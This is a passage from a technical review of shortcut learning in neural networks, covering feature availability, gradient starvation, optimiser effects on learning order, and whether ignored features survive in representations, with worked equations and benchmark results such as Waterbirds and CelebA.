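*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity from its availability, which earlier experiments often changed together. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the correct label. Availability covers the factors that make a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity justifies.

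Their synthetic data had a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was usually less reliable. Each feature was a single number, which they multiplied by a constant and spread along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Increasing the shortcut's constant made it more available without changing its predictivity. When neither feature is perfect, even the best possible classifier may use both, so some reliance on the shortcut is not a mistake. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured only the excess:

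shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

Reliance is how much more closely the decisions follow the shortcut than the core feature. The resulting bias lies between −1 and 1.

When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. When a shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even though it was less predictive than the core feature, and in one example the bias was 0.53. The bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear networks had little bias, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks found the same difference between linear and nonlinear networks, although it relied on several approximations.

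Both features in these experiments were linear, so they are equally simple when simplicity is measured by counting straight pieces. The network used them differently only because they differed in size in the input. But in Shah and colleagues' theorem, the network uses the linear coordinate even if it separates the classes by a much smaller distance than the slab coordinate does. A measure of availability therefore has to include both a feature's size and its shape.

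Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify images of a circle and a square, whose colours both helped predict the label. The network relied too much on the larger object, even when its colour was the less predictive of the two. This could help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. It may also explain why networks prefer different features on different datasets. Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture in synthetic images, but networks trained on ImageNet photographs tend to classify by texture.

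### When the simple feature does not settle the label

In the original MNIST-CIFAR data, the digit determines the label, so a network that has learned the digits gains almost nothing more from the photographs. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, instead used four labels (car, truck, cat and dog), with the photograph determining which was correct. In training, one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore narrowed the choice to two labels, and the network needed the photograph to decide between them.

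Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and photograph. The network labelled 99.73% of the images with the car-and-cat digit as either "car" or "cat". When such an image showed a dog, the network labelled it "cat" 99% of the time. It had used the digit to exclude "dog" and the photograph to choose the animal over the vehicle. Its overall accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs alone. But it distinguished vehicles from animals with 96.8% accuracy, close to the other network's 98.3%.

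The network therefore used the complex feature, the photograph, but only to choose between the labels that the digit left possible. When Du reversed the roles, so that the digit determined the label and the photograph only narrowed the choice, the network chose the digit's label 99.2% of the time, even when the photograph matched other labels. These results limit the claim that networks rely only on the simplest feature to cases where that feature predicts the label almost completely.

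The noisy linear coordinate in Shah and colleagues' experiment also did not fully determine the label, yet the networks did not learn the slabs. The results may differ because Du's digit left two possible labels for every training example, while the noisy coordinate was uninformative for only 10% of them.

### The amount of data

The description-length account of Marty and colleagues makes this idea precise. The total cost of a rule is

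L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label because the rule's predictions are imperfect. A complex rule becomes cheaper than a simple one when

N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

If the complex rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per example, the switch comes at 40,000 examples.

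The same arithmetic applies to the noisy linear coordinate. It leaves one bit of uncertainty for 10% of the examples, so a slab rule would save an average of 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits over Shah and colleagues' 40,000 training examples. A learner that minimised total description length would stay with the linear coordinate if a slab rule took over 4,000 bits more to describe, but would switch to the slab rule given enough data. Shah and colleagues used only one training set size in this experiment, so their result does not test that prediction.

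Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as small or large numbers. The digit's shape was the reliable feature, and in one set of experiments its colour was a simple shortcut. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. When colour was less reliable, the switch to shape took fewer examples.

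In another set, the unreliable feature was complex. The last column of pixels in each image held a watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns. The watermark helped predict the label in the training data, but a network had to memorise the patterns to use it. The networks relied on shape when they had an intermediate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. With a larger bank of patterns, they needed more data before they switched.

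Across these experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because it includes only rules that use one kind of feature at a time, but the networks shifted gradually. The estimates of L come from training networks on each feature separately. The theory can therefore predict which feature a network will use from how fast it learns each one alone, but it does not explain those speeds.

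### Parity experiments

Paren's experiments vary how predictive each feature is, how hard it is to learn, and the amount of data together. Each feature is the parity of about half the bits in a block, and the network has to discover which bits. A longer block makes a feature harder to learn, and random errors in the labels make it less predictive. The experiments compare a small Transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network.

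In one test, the first feature had 8 bits and was 85% reliable, while the second ranged from 6 to 12 bits and from 50% to 100% reliability. With 80,000 or more training examples, both architectures learned to use the better feature in every combination. This agrees with the description-length account and shows that the preference for easy features in Hermann and Lampinen's 256-example experiment need not persist with more data.

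The networks did worse when several weak features competed with a strong one. Paren combined five short features, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures generally failed to use the strong feature once it reached 10 bits. Both could learn a 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples when it was the only feature, so the weak features, or the extra bits they added to the input, must have made the strong one harder to learn. Supplying new examples at every step improved the MLP's results, but the Transformer often did worse.

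The Transformer had trouble with larger datasets partly because Paren didn't train it for long enough. On a single 18-bit parity with 80,000 examples, its training accuracy was only 50.6%, about chance, after 10,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, it reached 100% on both training and test data. More data can help a network learn a complex feature only if it trains for long enough. The comparison between architectures is less informative because the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP and used different training settings.

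Peters and colleagues flipped random bits in the training inputs, left the labels correct, and tested the networks on clean inputs. Transformers learned parities of 4 bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. At modest noise levels, the typical Transformer also did better on majority functions than the best of 300 LSTMs. But Transformers usually failed to learn randomly chosen functions of a few bits, even though their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible.

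Peters and colleagues trace this partly to simplicity bias and partly to the noise, which tends to make a simpler function the best predictor. If each bit has a 10% chance of being flipped, a feature that depends on one bit is right 90% of the time, but a four-bit parity is right only about 70% of the time. Input noise therefore makes complex features less predictive as well as harder to learn. A network that relies on a simple feature in such data may be making the best available predictions, and its mistake appears only on clean inputs.

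## How an easy feature holds back a harder one

Shah and colleagues' networks could learn the slabs once the linear coordinate was gone, so that coordinate had been keeping them from doing so. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) described one way this can happen, which they named gradient starvation. A network learns one feature more slowly because another feature has already reduced the loss.

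### The shrinking gradient

Take a task with two labels, coded +1 and −1, and a network that outputs a single score. The margin *m* is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the network is right and larger when the network is more confident. Cross-entropy then becomes the logistic loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

For any weight θ in the network, gradient descent makes a change proportional to

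g × ∂m/∂θ, where g = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

The term ∂m/∂θ is how much the margin changes when the weight changes slightly. The factor g is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. It starts near 0.5 and falls towards zero as the network becomes confident in the correct label. Each example has one value of g, which scales that example's contribution to the update of every weight. Once an easy feature has made the network confident in a photograph's correct label, that photograph contributes almost nothing to learning its other features.

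A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose every training example contains two features that both predict the label perfectly, and the first is three times as large as the second:

m = 3u₁ + u₂, with u₁ = w₁² and u₂ = w₂²

Gradient descent trains w₁ and w₂. The squares imitate a two-layer network, in which a feature's effect on the output is a product of weights. Both u₁ and u₂ start at 0.01. With very small steps, the trained parameters change at the rates

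dw₁/dt = 6g w₁ and dw₂/dt = 2g w₂

Since du/dt = 2w × dw/dt, it follows that

du₁/dt = 12g u₁ and du₂/dt = 4g u₂

In proportion to its size, u₁ always grows three times as fast as u₂. The factor g cancels when one rate is divided by the other, which leaves

u₁/0.01 = (u₂/0.01)³

With r = u₂/0.01, the margin is 0.03r³ + 0.01r. It reaches 5 when r is about 5.48, and the other rows of the table come from the same equation.

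| Margin | g | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (start) | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.65 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 3.31 | 0.069 |

At a margin of 5, the first feature supplies 99% of the margin. Training has nearly stopped for both features, although u₂ has hardly begun to grow. For u₂ to double from there, u₁ would have to grow eightfold, which would raise the margin to about 40 and lower g to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

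The second feature is not hard to learn by itself. Without the first feature, u₂ reaches about 2.4 instead of 0.055 in the same training time. The two-layer structure widens the gap between the features. If gradient descent trained u₁ and u₂ directly, they would be about 1.50 and 0.51 at a margin of 5, a ratio of 3 to 1 instead of 30 to 1. Smaller starting values widen the gap further. If u₁ and u₂ both start at 0.0001, u₂ is only about 0.0026 when the margin reaches 5.

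### Starvation as a formal result

In the worked example the second feature keeps growing, only more and more slowly. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a result about where training ends. They added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that gives training a definite end point. In their definition, feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the network's final response to feature 2:

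dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Here s₁ is the strength of feature 1 and z₂* is the response to feature 2 at the end of training. Starvation provably occurs when two features differ in strength and overlap slightly in the training examples. If each feature occurs in a separate example, there is no starvation, because each example has its own g.

The proof covers only the case of two labels and two features. It treats the network as a linear function of its weights, an approximation that works for very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. The "features" in the proof are directions computed from the network's gradients on the training data, and they may not correspond to anything a person would call a bird or a background.

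Pezeshki and colleagues also showed the effect in a small nonlinear network trained on points in a plane, arranged in two curved clusters. When no straight line could separate the clusters, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just fit between the clusters, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and its boundary ran very close to the data. Training longer, adding weight decay or dropout, and changing the optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

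A feature can also hold back another by being more common. Tachet des Combes and colleagues considered a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second, equally informative one. They proved that if 10% of the examples have the second feature and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the network's confidence is at most 72% on an example that has only the second feature. They then brightened every photograph of a dog in a training set and darkened every photograph of a cat. The network classified similarly altered test photographs perfectly but scored 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The network therefore used brightness, but not necessarily because it was common, since brightness is also a very simple feature.

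If confidence on easy examples is the problem, limiting it should help. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output, a method they call spectral decoupling. In their linear approximation, every training example then ends with the same margin, so the network cannot become more and more confident about examples that fit a shortcut while leaving the exceptions with low margins. The penalty would not help in the worked example above, because all the examples there are identical and already share one margin.

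On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond from dark hair, and only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. A version of the penalty with four settings to tune raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. On handwritten digits with a misleading colour, the penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The network trained with the penalty had still learned the colour. On blank coloured images, it followed the colour as often as the network trained without the penalty. But the network trained with the penalty was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it.

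The digit result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. In the training data, colour matched the label 80–90% of the time, while wrong labels limited shape to 75% accuracy, so a network that favoured colour was following the better predictor. The researchers also used the test conditions to choose the penalty's strength.

Removing an easy feature is a more direct test, because starvation implies that the network should then learn the other features better. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, tried this on microscope images of tissue, photographs of textiles and other images in which fine texture identifies the class. They deleted the lowest frequencies, which carry gradual changes such as shading, from both training and test images. Accuracy on ordinary test data rose by up to 10%, and the gains appeared with several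 architectures and optimisers. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, the gain was only 0.6%. The low frequencies were clearly interfering with learning, but the experiment does not establish that shrinking gradients were the cause.

### Order of learning in linear networks

A network can also learn a weak feature late when no other feature competes with it. The standard example is a two-layer linear network trained on squared error, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved exactly in 2013. The relation between inputs and targets in such a network splits into separate components, each with a strength *s*. From small initial weights, gradient descent learns the components one at a time, strongest first, and each takes a time roughly proportional to 1/*s* (restated in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026).

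The order follows from a short calculation for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Let *a* be the part of a component that the network has learned so far. It is a product of two weights, one per layer, and if they start equal, it changes at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because *a* is small, then speeds up and levels off at s. The component is half learned at time

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

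where a₀ is the starting value. With a₀ = 0.01, a component of strength 3 is half learned at t = 0.95 and one of strength 1 at t = 2.30. At t = 0.95, the network has learned only about 6% of the weaker component.

The speed at which each component is learned depends only on that component's own values, so learning a strong component does not slow a weak one. The weak component still reaches its full strength if training continues. Stopping early can leave it out because it is learned later, which is delay rather than starvation. Each component also accounts for a separate part of the target, so the result does not describe two features that carry the same information about a label. Starvation in the worked example depends on both the overlap between the features and the logistic loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

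### A linear shortcut beside an XOR feature

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a nonlinear network through a whole course of training. Each input has *d* coordinates, all equal to +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂

which is the XOR of the first two coordinates and serves as the core feature. Neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label alone. The third coordinate is the shortcut, and it equals the label except in a share ε of the examples, which are the counterexamples. The remaining coordinates are random.

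The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and both layers train together on the logistic loss. Every step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network cannot memorise the counterexamples. The proof divides training into three phases.

In the first phase, which is very short, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. From then on, every unit pushes the prediction towards the label that the shortcut indicates.

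In the second phase, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can too, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they fall far behind even though nothing suppresses them yet. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions on typical inputs depend entirely on the shortcut.

The third phase lasts for most of the training time. The margin is now large and positive on the majority of examples, and about equally large and negative on the counterexamples. The shortcut grows more slowly because g has fallen on the majority. The growth of the XOR weights slows much more, by an amount exponential in the average margin. At the end of the period analysed, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the counterexamples as d increases.

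Earlier work proved that the same kind of network learns XOR from roughly *d* examples, up to logarithmic factors, when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that when there is one, the network still relies on it after about that many examples. Their theorem does not cover unlimited further training.

It also requires counterexamples to become vanishingly rare as the inputs grow:

ε ≪ 1 / log d

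Only the third phase needs this condition. With an average margin of γ, the majority pushes the shortcut weights up in proportion to (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(γ)), and the counterexamples push them down in proportion to ε / (1 + exp(−γ)). The two forces balance when

γ = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

which is 2.9 for 5% counterexamples and 6.9 for 0.1%. Below this margin the shortcut keeps growing and the XOR feature stays suppressed. If ε is small enough, the balance point lies beyond the end of the period that the theorem covers.

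A shortcut need not be simpler than the core feature for a result like this. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, studied a small convolutional network in which both features are fixed patterns that differ only in strength. They proved that early in training the network learns the shortcut, while its weights on the core feature stay near their starting values. Their analysis gives the condition

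β_c³ < β_s³ (2α − 1)

where β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core feature and the shortcut, and α is the share of examples in which they agree. At 95% agreement, a shortcut only 4% stronger than the core feature satisfies it. At 60% agreement, it must be about 71% stronger. If the core feature is the stronger one, the network learns it first even when the groups are unbalanced. The cubes come from the network's unusual activation function, so the percentages would not carry over to other architectures.

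### When counterexamples stay common

In most datasets, the share of counterexamples is small but fixed. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature in this case. In simulations with 100 coordinates and enough counterexamples, the shortcut weights first grew past the balance point and then shrank. Several hidden units learned the XOR feature after about 500 steps. Other units still represented the shortcut, which the network never fully unlearned.

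They also derived a formula for when the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight in an idealised single unit. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, this happens at a time of about 18 with 5% counterexamples, 59 with 1% and 404 with 0.1%, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The XOR weight therefore takes about 22 times as long to overtake the shortcut weight when counterexamples are 50 times rarer. No proof yet covers a full network with a fixed share of counterexamples.

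In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already found in experiments that a network can keep learning the core feature, but slowly. In their main tests, the core feature, which determined the label, was the parity of 10 bits, and the shortcut was the parity of 4 other bits. The network saw new examples at every step. It learned the shortcut first and the core feature later, even when the two agreed in 99% of examples. The delay changed little up to a certain level of agreement and then rose steeply. Simpler shortcuts usually caused longer delays, but a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature could also slow learning considerably.

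Their theory gives the size of the slowdown. Suppose one part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible, so that it gives the shortcut's label a probability of 1 − ε, and the rest of the network has learned nothing. Then g is ε on the majority of examples and 1 − ε on the counterexamples. Its average is

(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε) = 2ε(1 − ε)

Without a shortcut, g would be 0.5. The shortcut therefore multiplies the gradient for the core feature by 4ε(1 − ε). This leaves 19% of the gradient when 5% of the examples are counterexamples, 4% when 1% are, and zero when there are none. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the counterexamples, even though they are so few.

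The calculation reconciles the two papers. If counterexamples make up a fixed share of the data, a fixed fraction of the gradient remains, and the network can still learn the core feature with enough new data. If their share shrinks as the task grows, the remaining gradient shrinks too, and the shortcut can dominate throughout the part of training that the theorem covers.

Real training usually repeats a limited set of examples, which makes the problem worse. Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature was associated with poorer final performance when data were limited. One likely reason is memorisation. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network fitted all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and once a network has memorised such an image, g is close to zero for that image too.

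In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, learning the core feature did not always remove the shortcut. Separate groups of hidden units carried the two features. When the shortcut usually matched the label, it could still be recovered late in training by retraining the final layer. When it matched only about 60% of the time, it faded as the network learned the core feature. A strong shortcut persists because, as long as the network's confidence in the core feature is limited, putting some weight on a cue that is usually right still lowers the average loss.

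A network can also learn the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. Qiu and colleagues observed this with staircase functions, which add up products of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on, so that learning each term helps with the next. Some remedies depend on the network learning the shortcut first. They train a network briefly, treat its mistakes as the counterexamples, and then give those examples more weight. On the staircase data, the examples selected this way matched the real counterexamples poorly, and worst-group accuracy did not improve.

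### Weight decay and late abandonment of shortcuts

A different account of late learning relies on the size of the weights. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that a network which relies on a shortcut has larger weights than one which uses the core features. Weight decay would then slowly shrink the weights until the network abandoned the shortcut. They derive a delay proportional to

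(1 / ηλ) × log(V_shortcut / V_core)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay and each V is the sum of the squared weights in that solution. Very weak decay should leave the shortcut in place, and very strong decay should prevent learning altogether.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders. When the border colour matched the class in half of the training images, accuracy on photographs without borders was 78.2%. It fell to 74.8% at a match rate of 80%, 58.5% at 95%, and 10.2% (chance level) at 100%. These figures agree with the gradient calculation, in which the core feature's signal depends on counterexamples, and the explanation based on weight size isn't needed to account for them.

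The evidence for that explanation is mixed. In the main comparison, with a 95% match, the weakest decay gave the best accuracy on borderless images (58–69%), ahead of the intermediate settings predicted to produce the switch (55–58%). Larger networks followed the expected pattern. A ResNet-18 scored 73.9% with weak decay, 78.1% with intermediate decay and 74.7% with strong decay. The predicted relation between decay strength and delay did not hold on these images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every setting.

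The theory also makes conflicting assumptions. Its main one is that the shortcut solution has larger weights, but one of its arguments for why networks reach the shortcut first assumes that the weights are smaller. Weight decay may affect when a network gives up a shortcut, but Truong and Truong do not establish that the size of the weights controls the switch.

### Changing the optimiser

The order of learning in linear networks comes from gradient descent, and a different update rule can change it. Muon is a recent optimiser that has become popular for training large language models because it is fast. It treats the gradient for each weight matrix as a set of directions with different strengths and makes the strengths approximately equal before updating the weights. It does this by replacing a gradient G = USVᵀ with approximately UVᵀ, where the columns of U and V give the directions and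 S holds their strengths. Spectral gradient descent is a simplified version that uses exactly UVᵀ and has no momentum.

In the two-layer linear network, spectral gradient descent makes all components grow at the same speed. A component's two weights each grow at a constant rate from near zero, so their product grows as t² and reaches strength s after a time proportional to √s. Weaker components therefore finish first, the reverse of the order under gradient descent. Discarding S also removes the overall size of the gradient, so a shrinking g no longer shrinks the update. But the method equalises the update across directions in a matrix, not across features. Two features that always appear together, like those in the worked example, can share one direction, and their relative sizes within it stay the same.

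Learning features at equal speed helps with rare classes. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) compared optimisers on data with unequal class sizes. Early in training, Muon and spectral gradient descent had a clearly lower loss on the worst class than gradient descent or Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks. In the setting they analysed, all the optimisers eventually reached the same solution, so the benefit was faster learning. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) summarises similar findings on text, where Muon learned rare classes better than Adam and matched it on common ones.

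When the data contain a shortcut, whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Muon does better depends on which feature is stronger. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, each with one added pixel whose position also indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature. SGD then relied on the digit alone for much longer than Muon did, and it reached a higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel. Muon learned the pixel from early on, and its final network followed the pixel more often than the digit when the two disagreed. Once the pixel was bright enough, Muon did better because SGD learned the pixel first.

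Learning everything at once was a disadvantage in two other tasks. The first used a linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources that shared one hidden layer. Every pairing of sources followed the same rule, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD learned the rule and gave the right outputs for the other 35. Spectral gradient descent fitted the training pairings just as well but failed on the rest. Its hidden layer used many more directions than the four the task needed.

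The second task was counting in a circle from 1 to 8 with different step sizes. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small Transformer on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on steps of −2. When trained with SGD, it predicted these sequences nearly as well as those with steps of 2, but when trained with Muon, it did poorly. The results from both tasks show that the bias towards strong components can help a network find structure that several tasks share. They don't establish which optimiser generalises better in practice, because both tasks are small and artificial, and SGD is often too unstable to train large models.

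Another approach keeps gradient descent but constrains it over several rounds of training. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used projected gradient descent to make networks learn a wider range of features. On MNIST-CIFAR, where ordinarily trained networks use the digit and ignore the photograph, probes of the middle layers recovered substantially more information about the photographs from late-round networks than from early-round ones. The method was less useful beyond this constructed case. When Yunis combined several networks and probed them on data unlike the training data, those trained with projected gradient descent did no better than networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

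## Whether the ignored feature is erased or only unused

Gradient starvation can stop a network from using a feature, but the representation may still contain that feature. This affects how much of the network needs retraining. If a classifier that relies on backgrounds still represents birds well, training a new head on a few hundred images can fix the classifier. Otherwise, the encoder needs more training too.

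### Shape, texture and colour

In their image experiments, Hermann and Lampinen measured what happens to features that the labels do not name. Their Trifeature dataset contains 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. In their Navon dataset, each image shows a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

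They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one property of an image while the other properties varied independently. They then fitted linear probes at several layers to predict every property. Chance accuracy was 14.3% on Trifeature, where the probes chose between seven values, and 4.3% on Navon.

Untrained networks already carried much of this information. Probes of an untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer decoded colour perfectly, and shape more accurately than texture. On the Navon dataset, probes of the same layer identified both the large and the small letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 25% for an untrained ResNet-50.

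Training made the labeled property easier to decode, unless a probe could already decode it perfectly. Training suppressed the other properties without erasing them. In AlexNet, the suppressed properties were easiest to decode at the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode in each fully connected layer after it.

Some of that loss may come from the network's narrow layers. Hermann and Lampinen narrowed AlexNet's fully connected layers to 29 units for Trifeature, and Sevetlidis found much greater losses in narrow representations than in wide ones in a synthetic experiment. But narrow layers cannot explain all of the loss, because training also suppressed the other properties in ResNet-50, whose final representation has 2,048 numbers.

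### Irrelevant properties that become easier to read

Training on labels can also make a feature easier to decode even when the labels don't depend on it. Lecture slides from Stanford describe a result by Hong, Yamins and colleagues, who trained a network to categorise objects and probed it for each object's horizontal position. The probe's estimates improved during training, although a good categoriser should give the same answer wherever the object appears.

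Learning has a similar effect in monkeys. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) compared neural recordings from two groups of three monkeys, one trained to tell eight objects apart and one that had not learned the task. The objects appeared at random positions, sizes and angles on varied backgrounds. Linear decoders read the objects' position about 20% more accurately from the trained monkeys' recordings, and their size about 50% more accurately. Accuracy for rotation did not differ reliably between the groups. Artificial networks whose object representations changed most like the monkeys' also came closest to predicting these gains.

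One possible explanation is that a network has to locate an object in a cluttered scene before it can identify it, which would make position and size easier to decode. Knowing an object's colour doesn't help the network name its shape in this way. A property can therefore be unrelated to the label and still help the network predict it. Hermann and Lampinen's results are safer to apply to properties that don't give this kind of help.

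### When two features both predict the label

Hermann and Lampinen also tested pairs of features that each predicted the label perfectly. In one version of Trifeature, every shape had its own colour, so a network could predict the class from either shape or colour.

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which either of two properties predicted the label, then fitted probes on images in which the properties varied independently. When shape and colour were redundant, a probe could read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, but shape was less decodable than in the untrained network at two of the three layers tested. When shape and texture were redundant, shape was much more decodable than texture, which fell below its untrained level at the last convolutional layer. The same properties were more decodable in ResNet-50, where training on redundant shape and colour also suppressed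 shape.

In a further test, one property always determined the label and a second matched the label in 10% to 90% of the images. Up to a match rate of about 80%, the second property was generally no more decodable than in an untrained network, and the amount of suppression hardly changed. At 90%, it was slightly more decodable than that. Once the network has learned the first property, keeping the second does little to reduce the loss.

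### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion using a method they call deep feature reweighting. They trained a network normally, then replaced its head with a new linear one fitted on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. Since the encoder did not change, any gain must have come from information already in its representation.

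On Waterbirds, a new head fitted to about 500 held-out images raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains the whole network to reduce its loss on the worst group, reached 91.4%. Average accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the new head relied less on the background, which is usually informative.

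Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, and on two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the shortcut. The team also trained encoders without any examples from the rare groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

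| Dataset | Original head | New head | Original head, no rare groups in training | New head, no rare groups in encoder training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

The new head relied on features the encoder had already learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead trained an entire network from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, it scored only 35.6% on the worst group. The original head's accuracy was also a poor guide to the encoder's quality. With stronger weight decay, the original head's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 24.1%, but a new head on the same encoder reached 88.0%.

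If the encoder is already good, methods that train the whole network to avoid shortcuts may mainly be improving the head. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) tested this by retraining the heads of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. Retraining the heads changed these scores to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points once both had new heads. On most datasets, the best group DRO networks gained nothing from retraining, which suggests that their heads already weighted the features well.

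### How much pretraining contributes

All the encoders in the table started from pretrained weights, so a feature that a new head recovers may have been learned in pretraining and not removed by training on the biased labels. To separate what the encoders learned in pretraining from what they learned from the biased labels, Kirichenko and colleagues trained new heads on balanced data for encoders with different training histories.

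| Encoder | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the dataset from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the information about birds came from pretraining on ImageNet. Training on the biased labels added only about four points to what the pretrained encoder already provided. Without pretraining, the worst group scored only slightly above chance. The background may have suppressed the bird features, but 4,795 images may also be too few to learn about birds from scratch on any background. The right comparison would be a network trained from random weights on balanced backgrounds.

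Training a stronger encoder on Waterbirds made almost no difference. Izmailov and colleagues tested a large ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. A new head scored 94.0% before the encoder was trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards. Many of the bird types in Waterbirds are classes in that larger ImageNet, so the encoder had already been trained to tell them apart. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary test of feature learning, especially after large-scale pretraining.

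The CelebA encoder learned about hair from its own training data, since it scored 85.0% without pretraining. But CelebA is an easier case than Waterbirds, because gender predicts hair color less accurately than the background predicts the type of bird. According to the group sizes that Kirichenko and colleagues list, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men in CelebA are blond, so a network that knew only a person's gender would do best by calling everyone dark-haired, and it would be right 85% of the time. The ordinary network averaged 95.3%, so it must have used the hair as well. In Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right answer 95% of the time, so using the bird as well can improve accuracy by much less.

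Fine-tuning sometimes suppressed the shortcut instead. In many of the networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained on CelebA, gender was less decodable than in the pretrained encoder. On Waterbirds, the decodability of the background showed no consistent trend.

They also compared architectures by training 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA. Networks with higher average accuracy on ordinary test data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after head retraining, whether they were convolutional networks or vision transformers. A better general-purpose encoder therefore seems to help more than a specialised method for avoiding shortcuts. Data augmentation sometimes did harm. On Waterbirds, for example, erasing random blocks of the image lowered accuracy after retraining, perhaps because a block can hide a whole bird but rarely a whole background.

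### Training from random weights

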